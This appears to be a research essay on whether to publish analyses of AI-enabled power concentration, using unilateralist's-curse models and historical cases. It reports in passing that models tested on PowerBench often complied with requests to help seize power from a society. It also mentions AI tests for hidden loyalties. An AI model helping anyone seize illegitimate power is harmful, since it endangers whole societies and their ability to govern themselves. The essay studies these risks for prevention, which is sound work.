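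The main exception began in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on how a strain of bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended publishing the papers without certain details, and a group of 40 flu researchers started a moratorium on such experiments. In February 2012 a meeting convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that the full versions should eventually be published. After the moratorium ended in early 2013, other manuscripts describing similar experiments came out, according to *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*. The moratorium had delayed this kind of work by about a year but had not prevented it.

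### Who could refuse an analysis of power concentration

Much of the best-known work on AI-enabled power concentration has never gone through a journal. The paper by Kwon and colleagues reached readers by several other routes. Formation Research hosts the full text, a forum post summarises it, Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* announced it in a newsletter, and a thread on X publicised it. The International Conference on Machine Learning also listed it. There is no sign that anyone wanted to stop the paper, but if one of these outlets had refused it, readers could still have found it through the others.

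Conferences have particularly little control over what becomes public. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, explains that conference reviewers judge papers on scientific merit. Authors often upload a paper to the preprint server arXiv while a conference is considering it, and conferences generally tolerate this, so a committee that rejected a paper as too hazardous might be rejecting something anyone could already read. A preprint server can also decline a paper, but the author can still post it on a personal website.

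Employers have more power, since they can make secrecy a condition of the job, as Conjecture did. But an employer's rule covers only its own staff, and an employee determined to publish can resign first. Suppose twelve researchers with the same harmful analysis (V = −1) work in four organisations of three people, and each organisation decides by majority vote. The chance that the analysis is published is 24%, compared with 87% if each researcher decides alone. Employers can thus remove much of the curse among their own staff, but it persists among organisations.

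Funders can act earliest, before anyone has written the analysis. Their influence was probably greatest when there were few of them. As more money enters the field, an applicant rejected by one funder for safety reasons can try another. Funders also have no leverage over authors who don't need a grant, such as someone writing under a pseudonym in their spare time.

Forums can remove a post, which denies its author a ready-made audience. The author can still post it elsewhere, and regular readers may look for it once they notice a deletion.

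AI researchers have tried to coordinate on release before. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with less capable versions. Shevlane observes that a staged release depends on coordination within the AI community, because it fails if others build and share the same thing. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2, and others eventually replicated it. Shevlane writes that the wider effort to get AI researchers to consider risk when sharing their work has progressed slowly and met resistance.

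### When some people ignore the norm

A norm can fail even if most of the field obeys it. Suppose twelve researchers each have the same kind of analysis, a norm forbids publishing it, and nine of them obey. The other three, the holdouts, decide for themselves. If V = −1, each holdout has a 0.841 chance of withholding the analysis. The chance that all three withhold it is 0.841 cubed, or 0.596, so it is still published about 40% of the time. The table gives the chance of release for other numbers of holdouts. The right-hand column assumes that the holdouts are more optimistic than their colleagues and overrate the analysis by half a standard deviation.

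| Researchers who ignore the norm | Chance of release if their judgement is typical | Chance of release if they are optimists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 40% | 67% |
| 6 | 65% | 89% |
| 12 | 87% | 99% |

Optimists are likely to be over-represented among the holdouts, because a norm of restraint looks most mistaken to people who think publication does good. In the worst case, everyone accepts the norm in general but makes an exception for drafts that seem clearly valuable. The three holdouts are then the people with the three highest estimates, and the analysis is published 87% of the time, the same as with no norm. The nine who comply would mostly have withheld it anyway.

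Holdouts also limit the damage a bad norm can do. If the norm wrongly forbids a useful analysis (V = +1), at least one of three holdouts with typical judgement will release it 99.6% of the time. A norm with a few holdouts therefore suppresses very little useful work and only some of the harmful work.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest encouraging compliance by excluding people from a vote if they won't accept its result. In a small field, researchers could also stop sending their drafts to anyone who ignores the norm. That would matter to an author who wants colleagues' comments and respect, but less to an outsider who never had them.

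### The hydrogen bomb article

The strongest gatekeeper in these examples was a federal court. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* from sources he said were unclassified. A professor who saw the draft urged the editors not to publish it and, when they refused, sent it to the Department of Energy. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

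The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes the injunction against The Progressive's article as one of the few American court decisions to block a story in advance. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on March 9, 1979 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. The magazine accepted that freedom of the press has limits, but denied that the article would do immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Warren saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. The editors said the article gave readers information essential to understanding how the country made and used nuclear weapons.

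Researchers who write about power concentration could have the same dispute. One might believe a general warning is enough, while another fears that nobody will take the danger seriously without a concrete account of how it could happen.

The injunction failed because it bound only one publisher. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published Hansen's letter, and several more threatened to. The government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November, eight months after the first order. The lawsuit had drawn far more attention to the article than it would normally have received in a magazine with a circulation of about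 40,000, and had given readers reason to think Morland's account was largely right.

No comparable law covers accounts of how a small group could seize power with AI. Such a law would let a government censor warnings about possible power grabs, including its own.

### The horsepox paper

In the second case, which involved no court, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta used manufactured DNA to assemble horsepox, a virus that is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox. Critics feared that publishing the work would make smallpox easier to recreate, and several wrote to journals asking them not to accept the paper, as MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* recounts. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Other journals had rejected it, at least partly because of the security risk, according to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox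 Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018).

The dual-use research committee at *PLOS ONE*'s publisher, made up of editors and outside experts, reviewed the paper and agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. Pandora Report calls that assessment "woefully insufficient" and says the committee presented no evidence for the benefits it expected. The research also fell outside the American rules on dangerous experiments, so a list of regulated work would not have flagged it.

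Noyce and Evans (2018) report in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they informed the WHO, obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They argue that talented scientists don't need a blueprint to use what is already in the literature, and that the work still requires advanced training and facilities that few people have.

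Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It has the right form, since any one of several journals could have published the paper, and those that rejected it on security grounds could not keep it out of print. Whether publication was a mistake is less clear. If the critics were right, the most optimistic journal prevailed over better judges, but if Noyce and Evans were right, the journals that refused were too cautious and the system worked.

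In response, *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) called for a new norm on experiments that increase the risk of a pandemic, along with stronger oversight. Two years later, the company that had funded the horsepox work announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. This time, "no one seemed to take note", according to *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020). That may be partly because vaccinia, which is used in smallpox vaccines, was already widely available. But the muted reaction also suggests that objections to a kind of research can fade once someone has published an example of it.

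### How AI adds potential publishers

Both cases involved rare expertise or long effort. Morland spent about six months on the article, and few laboratories could have assembled horsepox. Analysing AI-enabled power concentration was never that difficult, but doing it well has so far required knowledge of both politics and computer science. An AI system that can search both literatures, propose connections and criticise a draft makes similar work possible for one person with an ordinary education.

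*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) argues that more capable actors are more likely to generate hazardous information, even if they mean no harm. As AI improves, N, the number of actors who could each publish a hazardous analysis, could therefore grow much faster than the number of people who consider themselves researchers in the field.

This changes which analyses are at risk. With twelve potential publishers, one with V = −3 is fairly safe, because hardly anyone misjudges a draft so badly. The chance of release is only 2%. With 100 potential publishers it rises to 13%, and with 1,000 to 74%. (These figures assume independent errors. People who rely on the same AI system would share some of its mistakes, so the true increase would be smaller.)

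A larger N also makes partial compliance less effective. If three-quarters of 100 potential publishers obey a norm, 25 people still decide for themselves, and an analysis with V = −1 appears 99% of the time. To keep the risk at 40%, no more than three people can ignore the norm, which requires 97% compliance among 100 people and 99.7% among 1,000. Many of the newcomers won't know the norm exists.

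AI companies could act as gatekeepers by training their systems to refuse to write detailed accounts of how to seize power. At present this would be unreliable. The models in the PowerBench tests refused fewer than half of the requests to take power from a whole society, and they would presumably refuse even less often when an author asks for help with a warning about power concentration. A system that also refused those authors would obstruct researchers who are trying to prevent such concentration.

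A would-be usurper with capable AI may not need published analyses, but how much this reduces the harm of publishing depends on the reader. Lewis and colleagues argue that people can share easily discovered hazards fairly freely if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because those misusers probably know about the hazards already. Sharing is riskier if there are many unsophisticated misusers, for whom even an easy discovery can be an obstacle. It is also riskier with opportunists, who might never think to ask an AI system about the hazard.

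### What norms can still achieve

A norm that cannot stop publication may still delay it. Suppose twelve researchers with the same harmful analysis (V = −1) each make a fresh, independent decision every year. Without a norm, somebody publishes after an average of 1.1 annual rounds. If nine of them obey a norm against publishing, the average is 2.5 rounds, with a 21% chance that the analysis is still unpublished after three. A delay of a year or two is valuable if defenders use it to fix the weakness the analysis describes, but it achieves little if the only people who know about the weakness are keeping quiet.

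In biology, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that institutions and journals review high-risk manuscripts before submission and develop criteria for removing or delaying details of methods. Authors who write about AI-enabled power concentration could agree on similar criteria for the level of detail, and would benefit even if some ignored them. If twelve authors each aimed for the ideal level of detail, the most detailed version would overshoot it by 1.63 units on average. If nine of them deliberately wrote accounts general enough that only the other three could set the maximum, the average overshoot would fall to 0.85 units. The expected damage would fall from about three times what a single author would cause to about 1.3 times.

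Leaving out details can also do harm. In 2013, scientists who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin published their results without its genetic sequence, because they had found that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained strains of the organism, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed. A power-concentration analysis that leaves out its key steps is similarly hard to refute, and legislators might waste effort on a threat that a critic could have shown to be unrealistic.

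Norms may work best at limiting how prominent an analysis becomes. One person can publish an analysis, but making it prominent usually takes many others, such as forums that feature it, newsletters that mention it, conferences that invite its author and colleagues who cite it. The more of these gatekeepers decline, the fewer people will come across the analysis, even if none of them can keep it off the internet.

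Prominence can matter as much as content. Lewis and colleagues describe two cases in which publicity about a danger, rather than a technical method, inspired people to pursue it. Japan inferred that biological weapons were useful from Western powers' public repudiation of them in the Geneva protocols, and al-Qaeda started its own programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism.

Public criticism can also spread a hazard. Esvelt (2018) notes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that the horsepox paper led to media coverage that spelled out its implications, which spread the hazard further. Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud dispute over whether information should have been released shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most. It can also reward authors who want notoriety. Someone who thinks a published analysis is too detailed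 would usually do better to write first to its author, who may be willing to cut a passage.

Obscurity helps prevent misuse of an analysis only while the analysis is hard to find. A would-be usurper who can have AI systems search everything ever posted on the subject doesn't need to see it recommended on a forum or in a newsletter.

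## Whether the field publishes too much or too little

Higher thresholds, reviews and norms all lead researchers to publish less, which helps only if they would otherwise publish too much. The unilateralist's curse pushes a field towards too much publication, but fear, deference and employers' wishes can push it the other way. If those pressures are already stronger, more restraint does harm.

That harm could be large. Suppose twelve researchers can each release the same analysis, and all of them timidly underrate every draft by 1.6 standard deviations. Without knowing it, they already behave as if they used a threshold of 1.6, the best one for a group of twelve. They release a useful analysis (V = +1) 98% of the time and a harmful one (V = −1) 5% of the time. If someone then persuades them to adopt that threshold as well, they almost never release the harmful analysis, but they release the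 useful one only 15% of the time.

### Ellsberg and the historical record

Bostrom and colleagues, who propose the principle of conformity, concede that it is "not at all clear" that following it would have made things better in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. The paper's main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and would probably have lost a vote among people with clearance to read them.

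They reply that a broader electorate might have voted for the leak. They add that people may mainly remember the unilateral acts that turned out well, perhaps because the successes were rarer than the failures but more dramatic. Some failures are hard to forget, though. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, which many others could have done before him. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

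Even the person who acts may change his mind about whether he should have. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

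The remaining reply is that the curse may have done good by offsetting an opposite bias. If scholars were once far too deferential to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance, and correcting it would have made things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect this has changed in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality and for being first. With less deference to offset it, the curse may be more dangerous than it used to be.

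This last reply is a large concession, because it means that nobody can use the model alone to decide how much restraint a field needs. They also have to know what else influences the people in it.

### The case for acting alone

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, goes further and argues that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the harms. People already hold back because they want to fit in, are loyal to their friends, and see dissenters lose funding and promotion, or worse. Above all, better ways of doing things are hard to find. A general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle, so Hornbein wants anyone who opposes an action to point to specific harms.

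Hornbein's examples are Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Stanislav Petrov and Ignaz Semmelweis, and they support the argument to very different degrees. The model describes people who share a goal and disagree about what serves it. Schindler and Tubman defied people with opposite goals, and the principle of conformity doesn't require anyone to defer to Nazis or slaveholders. A reader of Hornbein's post made a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, noting that many of the people who kept them secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He did good by holding back, so his example does little to support an argument against restraint.

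Semmelweis is the best example of a lone dissenter who was right. He wanted doctors to wash their hands, and most of his colleagues, who also cared about their patients, were wrong to disagree. But a hospital could try hand-washing and stop if it failed. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* accepts that the freedom to act alone can be beneficial when the possible harms are minor and easy to reverse. An author, however, cannot take back a published account of how to entrench a small group in power.

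Research on power concentration does resemble Ellsberg's case in that some of the people who would prefer silence have different aims from the person publishing. An author has little reason to defer to an executive who objects to a warning only because it would restrict the executive's power.

Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where caution is warranted, but thinks that people there already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Yet the staff of *The Progressive* and the scientists who assembled horsepox apparently meant well. Neither claim is a good fit for research on power concentration, where well-meaning authors do most of the publishing and nobody has a good understanding of the harms of publication.

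The demand for specific harms is reasonable, but it leaves the curse in place, because careful people can weigh the same harms differently.

Readers of the post also argued about whether history is a good guide. One thought that earlier inventors mostly affected timing, since somebody else would have invented the machine gun slightly later, whereas some new technologies could settle humanity's future permanently. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. Extreme power concentration is permanent by definition, which increases the harm both from publishing a blueprint that helps a usurper and from failing to publish a warning.

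### How one cautious person can stop a warning

*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the spoiler case, where one veto is enough to block an action, to publishing. An author who posts something over everyone's objections acts unilaterally, and so does a reviewer who suppresses a post that all the other reviewers consider harmless.

Useful analyses can be blocked even without a formal panel that requires unanimity. A long study may need a funder to pay for it, an employer to permit it, a reviewer to approve it, and an author who is still willing to publish at the end. If any of the four can stop it, and each judges independently with the usual error, a useful analysis (V = +1) is published only 50% of the time. This mirrors the earlier result that four researchers who can each publish alone release a harmful analysis half the time.

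How much a veto matters depends on whether people can get around it. A reader of Davis's post pointed out that countries can often act despite a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Likewise, if one funder turns an author down, the author can try another or work unpaid. If two authors have the same useful analysis, and each has a separate funder, employer and reviewer, the chance that at least one of them publishes rises to 75%. But if all authors depend on a single funder, that chance cannot exceed 84%, however many authors there are.

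The curse and the spoiler case can therefore both occur in the same field. Anyone can write a short speculative post in an evening without approval from a funder or employer. A careful study that takes a year and requires access to officials or AI companies needs approval from several people. A field could therefore have too many hazardous posts and too few of the studies that would help defenders most.

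Some vetoes may also be dishonest. Davis suspected that people sometimes invoke the curse when they want to protect some group's power. That suspicion is especially serious here because the research is about who holds power. One safeguard is to ask objectors to explain, at least to a neutral reviewer, who could misuse the draft and how.

Davis suggested that forum votes could partly substitute for a veto, because readers would quickly bury a post that most of them thought harmful. Another reader replied that this fails for irreversible harms, such as the release of someone's home address, although authors do learn from the votes. Laypeople may also miss a hazard that experts can see.

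### Whom a publication helps

The argument so far treats V as a single number. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) break down only the security part of V. They ask whether a publication would help people who want to misuse the knowledge more than it would help people who want to prevent misuse, and they leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and civilian control over science.

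Three of their questions matter most for power-concentration analyses. The table applies them to a general warning that AI could help a small group take power, to a proposed safeguard, and to a detailed account of how a particular group could take power.

| Question | General warning | Proposed safeguard | Detailed pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would power-seekers get the idea anyway? | Usually, since the broad idea is already public | Often, though it may reveal a weakness they had missed | Less often, unless they have very capable AI |
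| Could they use it? | Very little, though it may prompt them to start looking | Partly, if it shows them what to evade | Yes, if they hold the right position |
| Could defenders use it in time? | It alerts them but fixes nothing | Yes, if few people have to adopt it | Only those able to fix that weakness |

On the first question, Shevlane and Dafoe count ideas that attackers would discover themselves or learn from one another, but deliberately exclude the possibility that another researcher would publish the same thing. They say an author should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This test is stricter than estimating the effect of one more publication, and it prevents authors from each justifying publication by saying that another would publish anyway.

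The same question applies to defenders. A general warning has little value for specialists who have heard it before, but it may still be new to a legislator.

Whether attackers can use an idea depends on how capable they are. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. In biology, many people lack the technical skill to reach that zone. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that experiments like the horsepox synthesis would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker.

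A plan to take power requires less laboratory skill but much more access. A student with no authority over soldiers, officials or AI systems can do little with it, and the head of a leading AI company may be able to get a better plan from the company's own models. A detailed pathway would probably most help people in between, such as a senior official or an executive who has access but has never worked out what it makes possible. Better AI would add less capable people to this group by helping them apply a plan, and remove others by helping them devise their own.

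Knowledge about defences can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI system that wrote fake news, partly to learn how to detect such articles. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. An author who proposes testing AI systems for hidden loyalties could similarly publish the case for the tests but show the test questions only to auditors.

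The third question explains why computer security researchers publish so freely. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse is often similarly hard to fix, because it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases.

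Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so a handful of decisions could put a technical safeguard against power concentration in place almost everywhere, if the companies' leaders want it. New rules about who may command a country's military AI would also be a safeguard, but they would need legislation in each country.

*The Coup That Arrived Early*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that safeguards proposed in early 2025 relied on a period for preparation that may no longer exist. If so, it is more urgent to publish general warnings and safeguards that companies can adopt quickly. But the case for publishing a detailed pathway is weaker if the vulnerability it describes would take years to fix, because a usurper could exploit it first.

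### Open strategy and restricted detail

Some people who study catastrophic risks have proposed discussing strategy openly while withholding dangerous technical detail, and these answers favour that compromise. The argument for it is that defenders need a full list of the dangers to decide which to tackle first, whereas an attacker needs a working method for only one. If separate groups keep the dangers they identify secret, nobody can compare them, and the danger that gets the most publicity may get more money than it deserves.

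The distinction between strategy and detail is the weak point, because a general idea can be hazardous. It may be better to ask which step a likely misuser would find difficult. If the hard part is coming up with the idea, a vague version reveals nearly as much as a precise one.

Another option is to tell only the people who need to know. In their guide to information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish note that mentioning an idea to one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit with little of the risk. This works best when the people who can fix a problem are few and easy to identify. But the people who could resist a seizure of power include employees, judges, legislators and voters, and nobody can brief all of them privately. Private disclosure could also backfire, because the person best placed to fix a weakness may be the one most tempted to exploit it.

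Selective disclosure also gives influence to whoever does the selecting. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this concern about Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gives trusted organisations access to AI capabilities that could cause serious harm in the wrong hands. The post accepts that those involved seem to be behaving responsibly, but objects that one private company decides whom to trust, with no agreed criteria. A private group that held the best accounts of how to seize power would deserve at least as much suspicion.

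These considerations favour publishing general warnings and most proposals for safeguards. A detailed pathway to power concentration is better suited to limited disclosure, and only when it describes a weakness that particular people can fix.

### Signs of too much caution

Most of the evidence that worries about information hazards can stifle a field comes from biosecurity. Crawford and colleagues complain that people end conversations by saying "Info hazard!" without explaining why, sometimes when the information is already public. Talented newcomers may see no discussion and assume that nobody is working on the problem. Others may move to forums with looser rules.

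Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 1972 a graduate student told others that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist who heard of the plan warned her supervisor that the virus caused tumours in small animals. The laboratory had not fully thought through this danger, and might not have done so if the student had kept quiet.

Other people in biosecurity report that even senior experts disagree about what counts as a hazard. Junior researchers then have no clear rule to learn, so they defer to their seniors and keep to a short list of approved projects. Advocates who cannot explain why they want a policy also make outsiders suspicious.

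Lewis, who had written about the horsepox case, disputed part of this diagnosis in a comment on Crawford and colleagues' guide. He argued that the main reason for discretion is often political rather than an information hazard. Biosecurity is a mature field with powerful interests and delicate politics, and a clumsy newcomer can alienate the people whose support a good idea needs. A co-author of the guide replied that several conversations about disease had nevertheless turned to information hazards.

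Only a few dozen people study AI-enabled power concentration, but this is weak evidence of over-caution because the subject and most of its funding are new. Some of the restraint is deliberate, however. 80,000 Hours considers the problem among the most pressing in the world and wants much more effort on it, but for now it advises most people to bear the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. It makes an exception for people who are well placed to help.

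How much the field loses by following that advice depends on what the missing people would have written. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar calls the overview a "waymarker" and lists basic open questions, including how much deliberate power grabs matter compared with more gradual processes. Researchers also disagree about whether to worry more about the head of an AI company or a head of state. They can debate such questions in public without describing a detailed pathway, and the answers would help authors judge the value of their own drafts.

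### Signs of too much publication

The evidence that the field publishes too much is equally indirect. Neither of the two prominent publications of 2025 includes an assessment of the risks of publishing it, and no group in the field appears to have published a review procedure. This is consistent with careless publishing, but also with careful private discussion of fairly safe material.

Authors also tend to overrate their own ideas and compete for credit, which adds to the concern. Armstrong describes how scientists who worked on dangerous flu viruses responded to criticism by relying on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general appeals to the pursuit of knowledge. These methods are designed for ordinary research.

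Psychologists have also begun to study such decisions. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments, some with elected policymakers, on choices that one person can impose on everyone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* cites evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law reason in ways that produce the curse, so researchers on power concentration are probably not immune. But experimental scenarios leave out the employers, funders and friends who might talk a real author out of publishing.

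### What each side would need to show

Much of the disagreement may be about N, the number of potential publishers. Suppose every author raises her threshold from 0 to 1.6. With twelve potential publishers, this prevents the release of 82 of every 100 harmful analyses (V = −1) and suppresses only 2 of every 100 useful ones (V = +1). If useful and harmful releases matter equally, the change is worthwhile as long as there is at least one harmful analysis for every 38 useful ones. With only one potential publisher, the same change prevents the release of 15 of every 100 harmful analyses and suppresses 57 of every 100 useful ones, so it is worthwhile only if harmful analyses outnumber useful ones by almost four to one.

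The claim that the field publishes too much needs evidence that several people often have the same material, that some of them withhold it because they fear misuse, and that published accounts teach people with the relevant access something they would not soon have worked out themselves. A documented attempt to seize power with the help of a published analysis would be very strong evidence, but it might come too late to be useful.

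People who think the field publishes too little need examples of concerns about hazards stopping useful work. A funder refusing to support a project because of such concerns would count, as would a researcher leaving the field because of them rather than for lack of jobs. So would an institution failing to adopt a safeguard because nobody had told it about the danger.

Authors could produce some of this evidence themselves. Whenever they withhold a draft, they could set a date, perhaps two years later, for an independent panel to read it in confidence. If the panel would have released most of the drafts, the authors have probably been too cautious. If most still look dangerous, the authors were probably right to withhold them, and the panel could check how many of the same ideas had become public anyway.
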